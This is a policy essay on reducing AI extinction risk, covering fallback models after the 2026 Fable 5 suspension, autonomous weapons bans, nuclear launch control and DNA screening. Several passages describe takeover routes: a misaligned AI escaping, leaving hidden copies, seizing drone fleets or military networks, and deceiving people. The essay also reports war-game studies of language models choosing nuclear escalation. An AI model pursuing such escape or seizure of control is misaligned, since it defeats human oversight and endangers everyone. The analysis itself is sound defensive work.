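The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. A person who approves every step slows the system down, and someone who nearly always accepts its advice has little reason to keep checking. An agent can also improve its own answers by choosing what to read or which experiment to run. Turning a tool into an agent can be easy. A programmer can connect a language model to software that carries out whatever action the model suggests, reports the result back and prompts it for the next step.

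Branwen's argument is about incentives, so it doesn't rule out a world of tools. A law could require human approval for certain actions, but it would have to bind everyone able to connect a model to other software. If developers released the weights, that could be almost anyone. People could also misuse tools, since someone planning a pathogen attack could carry out the steps without an agent.

Companies have adopted AI agents faster than the means to control them. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a July 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. In it, 79% of organisations had no tested way to stop an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. A rule that kept frontier models as tools rather than agents would protect against takeover far more directly than hospital backups, but it would be much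 harder to enforce.

### What happened when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested how well AI customers could fall back on older models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

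Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because of an export-control order it received on 12 June, but its other models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, two weeks after the order. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026) describes a two-week standoff in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while Tom's Hardware counted 18 days in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days and most Fable 5 users were without the model for about 19.

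The obvious substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. It remained available, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports that agents used by one software company's customers switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and stayed on it after Fable 5 returned, unless someone changed them back. The transition may have been less smooth elsewhere. According to a report by The State of AI, work in progress failed and only new requests went to a weaker model.

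The research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback. It told them to decide which tasks an alternative model could do, and to pause work that couldn't tolerate lower quality. A substitute that keeps a service running can still make it less safe, especially if nobody notices the drop in quality.

Before the main system returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. But testing whether a filter blocks a known method of misuse doesn't reveal whether the model has dangerous goals, so this test would be a poor precedent for bringing back a system that had tried to escape.

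It is also unclear whether the substitute was safer. Anthropic says its tests confirmed that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers reported Fable 5 finding. All eight of the other models it names could also write the one demonstration of an attack. If so, moving users to Opus 4.8 did nothing to prevent the behaviour that had alarmed the government. Anthropic opposed the order, so it had an interest in reaching this conclusion. Mishcon de Reya points out that the conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the company's earlier warnings about how dangerous Fable 5 could be.

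Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Most could return to a model they had used the week before. The suspension shows that customers can manage without a frontier model for almost three weeks when a recent predecessor remains available. It is much weaker evidence of how they would manage if they lost every recent model at once, after spending years reorganising their work around them.

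The order also didn't require Anthropic to stop running the models internally. According to Anthropic, it barred foreign nationals on the company's staff from using the models but didn't cover American employees. A misaligned model inside the company could have kept running while the public used the substitute.

Anthropic has kept a limited fallback. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request now goes to Opus 4.8 and the user receives a notice. A false alarm then leaves the user with a weaker answer instead of none, which makes cautious filters less frustrating.

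### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it doesn't require a fallback. The European Commission's *Article 15* allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan doesn't have to provide a substitute. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, which contains an explanatory passage, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when the system detects an anomaly or goes outside set limits. Such an interruption would be enough for a machine that is safe when it stops, but not for a hospital service that patients need.

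The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to the safe fallback proposal, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider backups, not require them. The bill also mentions returning to an earlier version of a system, and the Secretary would have to consider whether intervening could disrupt critical infrastructure. An emergency order could include any of the four shutdown abilities that companies would have to maintain. Moving users to a backup isn't one of the four, though the wording allows other proportionate measures.

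The bill's duties would fall on AI companies, but their customers know which services can't stop. A developer can keep an older model ready without knowing whether a hospital's software works with it. Rules for critical sectors could fill this gap. According to the Mondaq article, various regulations already require organisations to prepare for foreseeable disruption, and the June suspension has made the sudden loss of an AI model foreseeable.

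Contracts give customers little protection. Anthropic's standard terms, which the Mondaq article quotes, let the company suspend a service that becomes unlawful and exclude liability for the customer's losses. Customers therefore have reason to prepare even where no law requires it. The article recommends that they test fallback plans that use another AI provider, traditional technology or manual work.

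### Dependence and the decision to shut down

The more people depend on a system, the more they hesitate to use its off-switch, because a shutdown after a false alarm would do more damage. Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that an alert is correct. A shutdown would prevent losses of *L* if the alert is correct, but would cause losses of *C* either way. On these figures alone, they should shut the system down if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

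In a hypothetical case, shutting down an AI system would cost $20 billion in lost services and prevent $100 billion of damage if the alert was correct. Officials should shut it down only if they are more than 20% confident in the alert. If fallback systems reduce the cost to $2 billion, the threshold falls to 2%. Officials could then act on an early, ambiguous warning instead of waiting for proof while the AI system gained access to more computers.

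If officials knew that extinction was at stake, *L* would be so large that they should act even without a fallback. But an early warning might look like an ordinary fault or a security problem. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the hacking tests after the alert of 27 June. With a fallback, people can have good reason to shut the system down even if they underestimate the danger.

The benefit depends on how long the substitute can do the AI system's work. The Mondaq article gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent registers new clients, runs compliance checks and sends out contracts. The firm might tolerate a few days without the agent, but weeks or months could be disastrous. A hospital using paper records could have the same problem. A fallback that lasts a weekend may not be enough, because people must find and remove any hidden copies of a dangerous system before restoring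 it.

Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies may be especially exposed because many of them rely on the same frontier models. If one model went offline, its customers would all look for substitutes at the same time. A company that planned to switch to another provider might find that the provider had no spare capacity, even if the switch had worked in a test with only one customer.

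Fallbacks could also slow dependence on AI. Staff who regularly practise working without it keep their skills, and a service that must run on paper for a day has to keep some manual processes. But a reliable backup might make managers more comfortable giving AI important jobs. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, told ITPro that the right safeguards can make organisations more confident about investing in AI. He was talking about safeguards in general, but the same could be true of fallbacks.

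A hospital that can fall back on an older AI model can shut down the newest one, but it still depends on AI and perhaps on the same company. Manual procedures and rule-based systems would let it keep running without AI. They are more expensive to maintain and may perform worse, so regulators would probably have to require regular tests of them, at least in essential services.

Fallback systems would help less inside the companies that build frontier models. A developer that shut down a model it was using to design a successor would lose research time and perhaps its lead over a competitor, and an older model would recover only some of that. Fallbacks could help against a takeover attempt that began after a model was in wide use, when concern about disruption might otherwise delay a shutdown, but they would do little against one that began in the developer's own data centre before release.

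Fallbacks also help only slightly with the other routes to extinction. Moving customers to an older, weaker model could deprive someone planning a pathogen attack of useful help, provided that model lacked the dangerous knowledge. Military staff who could still assess warnings without AI would be less likely to trust a false one in a crisis. Manual skills would preserve some of people's bargaining power if human influence gradually declined, but a hospital can practise with paper charts every month and still employ fewer people each year.

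## Would a ban on autonomous weapons lower extinction risk?

People who want to ban autonomous weapons mostly want to protect civilians and keep humans responsible for decisions to kill. A Human Rights Watch official speaks of "existential dangers" in the organisation's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), but the harms it lists, such as unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias, would not cause human extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, has argued that people worried about extinction should care about these weapons too.

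### The proposal and the Geneva talks

The usual proposal would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would prohibit those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Aguirre would start by banning small drones designed to kill individuals and generally leave automated missile defences legal.

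*Rolling text* (2025), by the United Nations expert group GGE on LAWS, provisionally defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This would probably exclude software that only advises a commander, but it doesn't require the weapon to use AI. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that critics of a similar American definition say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

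In November 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva for their five-yearly review of the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

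The CCW works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of a report in The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise. The article describes European and NATO states, China and Iran as open to a new protocol, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

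The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" possible rules by 2028. The expert group will recommend whether they should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. But some governments had accepted the expert group's earlier work only because it did not commit them to anything. According to a UN transcript, Turkey's representative said the country could join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

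States can also avoid a veto by negotiating in another forum, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. But countries that would have vetoed the treaty could stay out of it.

### Could a ban prevent accidental escalation?

When soldiers fire across a border by mistake, officers may realise and order them to stop. Autonomous weapons could leave no time for this. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues give the example of a weapon that patrols a border, mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side also had autonomous weapons, the two sides could exchange fire several times before anyone in either country understood what had happened.

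Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, argues that competition would make such accidents more likely. An army wants its own weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit predictable weapons, so designers have a reason to make them improvise. Designers also have a reason to make weapons react faster than their opponents. Two such forces could interact in ways that neither government foresaw and too quickly for people to intervene.

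Human leaders could also create the danger themselves. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaders try to look tough during negotiations by programming stricter border policies into their drones. One violation then triggers an automated response, which crosses another boundary and triggers the next response. The leaders find this escalation hard to reverse, partly because backing down would make them look weak.

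Even a small chance of escalation matters if armies use the weapons often. Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, imagines a commander who knows that a drone has an 87% chance of succeeding but not that it has a 1% chance of escalating the conflict. If an army flew 100 such missions with independent risks, the chance of at least one unintended escalation would be about 63%.

The net effect on war is less clear. A commenter on Aguirre's post argued that incidents would be less likely to escalate if they destroyed machines instead of killing soldiers. But *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers makes it politically easier to start an offensive war. Both effects could be real, in which case more conflicts would start but each would be less likely to escalate.

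### What war games have found

Experiments on AI and escalation have mostly tested language models as advisers or leaders. The most recent, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, varying the wording and the country making the decision. The models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers ran every prompt five times and shuffled the options.

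The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Choosing at random would have produced a rate of 40%, since two of the five options were nuclear. Most of the models' nuclear choices were threats, and the model most likely to choose nuclear use did so in only 1.9% of its answers. Their inconsistency is more worrying, since all five runs agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts. A government that tested a model once could easily misjudge what it would recommend in a real crisis.

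Models escalated much further in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where they had to respond to an opponent over many turns. Payne ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence.

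Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios, but the result supports the concern about machines that shorten the time for decisions.

The games also included random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player was told it was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two, but only after GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme nuclear actions.

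In an older experiment by Rivera and colleagues, eight simulated countries responded to one another over 14 days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which reviews experiments of this kind, adds that models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

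Few of these results show whether people would do better. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues describe the same finding more cautiously, saying that models can be more aggressive and that their answers change with the scenario.

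These experiments are evidence for keeping language models away from decisions about war, but none of them tested an autonomous weapon, and a ban on such weapons wouldn't keep the models out of those decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that escalation could emerge from automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without any AI deciding to start a conflict. A ban would remove one of those elements, but leaders could still receive bad advice from a machine and have too little time to question it.

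### From fewer wars to lower extinction risk

Aguirre doesn't need a large effect to justify a ban on humanitarian grounds. Suppose *N* is the number of soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons would save, *M* is the number of people a nuclear war would kill, and the weapons raise the chance of nuclear war from *P*₁ to *P*₂. They cost more lives than they save if:

(*P*₂ − *P*₁) × *M* > *N*

The sceptical commenter estimated *N*. State conflicts killed about 87,000 people a year when he wrote, so a 25% reduction would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. If a nuclear war would kill four billion people, the middle of Aguirre's range, autonomous weapons would cancel that benefit if they raised the chance of nuclear war by 0.016 percentage points. He accepted that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects, but he thought Aguirre had overestimated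 how much the weapons would increase that risk.

The case that a ban would lower extinction risk is much weaker, because RAND's researchers expected some people to survive even a full nuclear exchange. Suppose a ban cut the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 9%, and one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. The ban would prevent an expected 40 million deaths from the war itself but lower extinction risk by only one in 100,000.

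### Could a ban keep cheap mass killing out of reach?

Aguirre argues that some small drones could count as weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill many people without commanding an army. Such a drone would need little more than a small aircraft, a bullet and the components of a smartphone. He thinks factories could plausibly make them for $100 each. If half failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The drones might fit in a shipping container.

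The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could find autonomous weapons increasingly easy to get, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Few such groups could make hundreds of thousands of drones themselves, so they would probably have to buy or steal them. A ban could help because they couldn't do that if no state or arms company produced the drones. Aguirre considers small states that make or buy the weapons a far greater danger than terrorist groups acting alone.

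The commenter doubted that a swarm would be so deadly. He wrote that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres and longer-range ones would cost far more. He thought a swarm released from one container might take half an hour to cover a 10-kilometre radius, the noise of the first explosions would warn people to stay indoors, and the drones would soon run out of power. Aguirre replied that the commenter was assuming little improvement in the weapons but defences at every vulnerable place. Neither had a test of a large swarm to support his estimate.

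The basic technology for such weapons is already accessible. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin describes how 31 homemade drones, each worth about $200, attacked a Russian base in Syria and caused millions of dollars of damage. The attack was far from mass killing, but it suggests a limit to what a ban could do. A treaty can stop an arms company from selling finished weapons more easily than it can stop someone from adapting ordinary drones.

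Killing everyone with drones would be far harder than killing 100,000 people. Turchin calculated that killing ten billion people would take $300 billion worth of $30 drones, even if every drone killed someone. That figure left out delivery, and a small drone's battery lasted only about ten minutes. At Aguirre's estimate of $400 per death, killing today's eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion. Turchin notes that biological weapons might cost thousands of times less. A pathogen spreads from person to person, whereas an attacker has to build and deliver another drone for nearly every death.

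Turchin thinks drone swarms would become a global catastrophic risk under four conditions:

- general AI develops slowly compared with narrow AI and manufacturing;
- drones cost less than $1 each;
- defences lag behind;
- governments build swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

He concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human existence, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. In such a war, nuclear weapons could destroy cities and bunkers, pathogens could reach remote places, and drones could attack people scattered in between. A ban could remove one way to hunt survivors. This effect is more relevant to extinction than preventing the first attack, but it would matter only in a war that had already killed most people.

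### Could a ban deny an AI or a small faction an army?

Armed robots could make a takeover easier because a misaligned system that gained control of them would not have to persuade people to fight for it. Turchin argues that a standing robot army would make killing everyone computationally simple, and illustrates this with a short program that finds a human, kills the human and repeats. The system would still need to keep the robots supplied and working, but it could skip much of the scientific work of designing a new weapon.

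A small group could use the same army without the risk that soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians or to join a coup. Aguirre points out that a weapon able to refuse its user's orders would bring its own danger of losing control, while one that always obeyed would remove an existing barrier to atrocities. Another commenter on his post worried about lasting global totalitarianism rather than extinction, because autonomous weapons could let autocratic governments survive without popular support.

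The evidence for this mechanism is mainly scenarios. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes one in which countries deploy millions of drones along their borders and gradually hand almost all control of them to AI. Armies haven't reached that point. According to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, activists say drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet in large numbers. If states obeyed a ban, it could stop them from building such a drone force before an AI was capable of seizing it.

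One objection to relying on a ban is that an AI able to cause extinction wouldn't need somebody else's weapons. It might deceive people into helping, release a pathogen or build its own machines. Turchin reports that some AI safety researchers therefore consider autonomous weapons a distraction from superintelligence.

The objection is strong for a superintelligent system but weaker for one that has escaped control and can't yet build factories. Without an army to seize, such a system might have to spend longer gathering money and recruiting people, which would give investigators more chances to notice and stop it.

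Banning autonomy also wouldn't necessarily remove the weapons. A country could keep thousands of armed drones and require a person to approve every strike remotely. An AI that took over the communications system could give the approvals itself. Aguirre acknowledges that swarms piloted by people would give the United States most of the advantages of autonomous ones, and a hostile AI that took them over could gain many of those advantages too.

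Armies want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the radio signals that control remote ones. An autonomous drone that ignored radio signals after launch might also be harder for an AI to hijack, so remote control could even be worse in this respect. To stop an AI from seizing a large force of armed drones, a treaty would need to limit their number or require physical controls that nobody could override through a network.

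### Would a ban slow the military AI race?

Governments don't know how much autonomous weapons will change war, and this uncertainty encourages them to invest. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue that policymakers may overestimate the weapons because they fear falling behind. Rivals then respond by investing too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example of such investment, the US Replicator programme, which aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025. Armies also need combat to learn whether the weapons work, so some leaders might seek a conflict to test them in.

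If rival governments obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons, they would have one less reason to race to develop AI. Less competition could lower extinction risk if it led them to test AI more carefully or delay systems they couldn't control.

But a weapons ban would leave militaries with most of their reasons for wanting AI. Governments could still use it for intelligence, cyberattacks, planning and advice to commanders. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues list American, Israeli and Chinese command or targeting systems alongside drones, ships and ground vehicles. They want a separate ban on "AI generals" (systems that issue orders to human soldiers) because a ban on weapons that fire by themselves wouldn't cover such systems.

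They also describe an unusually small gap between civilian and military AI. This further weakens the case that a ban would lower extinction risk, because companies would keep developing more capable general models for ordinary customers. A government forbidden to use AI in drones might spend the money on other military AI, possibly including the general models that create the greatest danger of takeover.

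Even if every government knew it would be safer without an arms race, each might keep racing because it expected the others to cheat. A treaty therefore has to give each country good reason to believe that its rivals are complying.

### Could states check compliance?

Inspectors can count missiles or look for a factory, but much of what makes a weapon autonomous is software. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into a target, may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that AI carries out. A country could show inspectors the human-controlled mode and change the setting later. It could also comply for years, then make its whole fleet autonomous with a software update at the start of a war.

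Wallach has little confidence that a ban would work, because effective verification and compliance are so difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced military model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It concludes that no arms-control agreement could realistically be enforced if armies deployed such models today. Even inspectors with full access to a weapon might therefore be unable to predict how it would behave in a crisis.

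Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues propose a voluntary international forum that would set and update testing standards. Each government would test its own weapons, so it wouldn't have to reveal secrets. The standards could reduce accidents, because armies already want to avoid weapons that fail or attack the wrong target. They would be much less useful against cheating, since each government would be checking itself.

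A narrower ban might be easier to verify. Aguirre suggests starting with a ban on small anti-personnel drones, supplemented by rules on tracking, sales and human control. A factory making millions of armed drones is easier to detect than a hidden software setting. But inspectors could still struggle to tell preparations for weapons production from an ordinary drone business, and a country could keep the weapons software ready without installing it.

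### Would the countries that matter join?

Two of the largest nuclear powers were among the countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva. In conference slides, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that a ban wouldn't win enough support because armies already have too many autonomous weapons and find them too useful. They add that states tend to ban weapons that are both inhumane and not very effective, and autonomous weapons aren't necessarily either. Instead of a ban, they recommend limiting how armies develop and use these weapons.

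Aguirre thinks agreement is more likely on small anti-personnel drones, because they give major powers relatively little military advantage. He also says no serious advocate wants one side to disarm alone, in reply to the objection that a country would lose a war by giving up weapons its enemies kept. But a treaty without the main military powers would leave its members in much the same position as if they had disarmed alone.

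People also disagree about which precedent applies. The sceptical commenter doubted that the world had learned much about controlling advanced AI from the Ottawa Treaty on landmines. Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention, which, according to Tech Policy Press, prohibits development, stockpiling and use. A similar ban on drones would be harder to enforce if legal civilian products contained nearly all the parts.

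Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, thought it plausible that all legislation in this area was a bad idea, and objected that supporters had not shown that more rules would work and do more good than harm. The demand for evidence is fair, but it doesn't show that a well-designed treaty would fail. Aguirre also argues that a weapons treaty would be practice for governing more powerful AI, but that depends on what governments do afterwards.

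### What a signed ban and an obeyed ban would change

A ban would do little to reduce the risk of war between great powers unless those powers joined. An agreement between Austria and Brazil can't prevent American and Russian drones from firing at each other. A treaty that the great powers all signed but secretly broke could even be dangerous, if leaders planned for human reaction times and then faced weapons that responded in seconds.

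A ban on autonomous weapons could lower the risk of extinction from great-power war if countries obeyed it. Suppose 20% of that risk came from wars started by clashes between autonomous weapons. If the ban prevented 80% of those clashes, but a quarter of the wars they would have started happened anyway, the risk of extinction from great-power war would fall by 12%. Total extinction risk would fall by much less, because war seems less likely than AI takeover to kill everyone.

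Signing a ban would do almost nothing to prevent takeover by a misaligned AI if states kept weapons that could become autonomous with a software change. An AI capable of seizing military networks might well be able to make that change itself. If governments obeyed the ban and also did not build large remote-controlled fleets, they could deny armed force to a moderately capable system, but they would do little to stop a superintelligence that could obtain or design other weapons.

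Partial compliance with a ban would help most against misuse. Every arms company that stopped making small anti-personnel drones would leave fewer for terrorists to buy or steal, even if others continued. Full compliance could prevent many deaths but would barely change extinction risk.

A ban that governments obeyed could slow people's gradual loss of influence if it kept those governments dependent on human soldiers and police. But the CCW governs weapons in armed conflict, so a new protocol might not stop a government from using armed robots against protesters. Aguirre's proposed ban also excludes non-lethal autonomous weapons, though he warns that very effective ones could let authoritarian governments subdue their people cheaply.

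## Do bans on other uses of AI reach the routes to extinction?

Most of the AI uses governments have banned so far have little to do with human extinction. But a few narrow measures restrict a step on one of the four routes. The best example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might need to make a pathogen.

### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025. They target manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance that violate fundamental rights, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two more, on sexual images, apply from 2 December 2026. Breaking any of the ten bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act.

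| What Article 5 bans | Nearest route to extinction |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm | Takeover |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to cause such harm | None |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly | Gradual loss of influence |
| Predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime | Gradual loss of influence |
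| Collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases | Gradual loss of influence |
| Inferring emotions at work or in schools, with exceptions | Gradual loss of influence |
| Inferring race, politics or religion from biometric data | Gradual loss of influence |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Gradual loss of influence |
| Making intimate images of people without their consent | None |
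| Making child sexual abuse material | None |

The ban on manipulation comes closest to the takeover route, because a misaligned system might have to deceive people into helping it. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a company could break it without meaning to. But the company would pay the fine, usually after the harm, and the threat of a fine wouldn't deter the system itself. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, when a takeover attempt might begin.

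The surveillance bans are relevant to gradual disempowerment because automated surveillance could help a government suppress protest. However, the Act's military exclusion also covers national security, and a government that feared its own citizens could call the surveillance a security matter. None of the bans would stop companies and states from replacing people with AI, which is how gradual disempowerment begins.

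Because of the military exclusion, Article 5 also does not cover AI in a war between great powers. It does not mention pathogens either. Lawmakers wrote it to protect people's rights, so it is a poor test of whether a use ban designed to reduce extinction risk could do so.

### Keeping nuclear launch in human hands

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states, but not Russia.

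Both are political statements with no inspections or penalties. A later government could abandon them, and Biden left office two months after his statement with Xi. But few leaders want to give up the power to decide, so governments have a strong reason to comply. This also means the commitments may not change much.

Bans on AI control of nuclear weapons would matter most if a government feared that an enemy would destroy its leadership before it could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that it could still retaliate after such an attack, though accounts differ on how much of the system was automatic. Faster weapons could tempt other states to build a similar system with AI.

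A government that promises to leave launch decisions to humans can still use AI to detect missiles, judge whether an attack is real and recommend a response. The promise also wouldn't stop an AI from deceiving those humans or taking control of the weapons, two of the dangers RAND identified.

In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. If an AI had instead sent his superiors a confident report of an attack, a human would still have decided whether to launch, but would have had only minutes to question the report.

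The 2022 commitment is stronger on this point because "informing" a decision includes warning and analysis. But officials could satisfy it by having someone approve an assessment that AI had mostly written. A stricter rule could require a second warning channel that doesn't use AI. Even this rule would lower extinction risk only slightly, since RAND expected some people to survive a full nuclear exchange.

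### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA is a narrow measure that could reduce the risk from engineered pathogens. An AI model can help someone design a virus, but the attacker must still turn the design into physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls the companies that make DNA and RNA to order one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and being able to do it. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with known pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order.

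In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate how much this would help. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The table shows the median expert's answers, from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Assumption | Annual risk |
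|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards on models and DNA orders are in place | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, almost 90% of that increase. That is a large effect for measures that don't limit AI's general capability. But the 0.4% forecast is for several measures together, so we can't tell from it how much screening alone would reduce the risk.

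The package was also demanding. Governments would have to require frontier models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download their weights, and companies would have to make the models' safeguards harder to get around. Major economies would have to make DNA companies screen customers and orders. But developers do release capable models for download, especially in China.

Most of the participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the research organisation SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers would put the annual risk at about 1.5%.

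A written test is a poor substitute for laboratory work, though. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from summer 2025. Some of the models had their biological safeguards removed. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the people with language models had completed three core tasks in reconstructing a virus, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

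Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that 65 forecasters responded to this result by lowering their median estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%. This was a separate survey with a slightly different question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

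The forecasters behind these medians disagreed enormously. Before the trial's results came out, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts are reasonable evidence that informed people expect screening and model safeguards to help, but weak evidence of how many epidemics these measures would prevent.

### From an epidemic to extinction

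An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 million to 100 million, which is at least 500 times as many. Humanity recovered from that pandemic. A pathogen would have to be far deadlier than the 1918 virus to cause extinction, and something would also have to kill the people who had isolated themselves.

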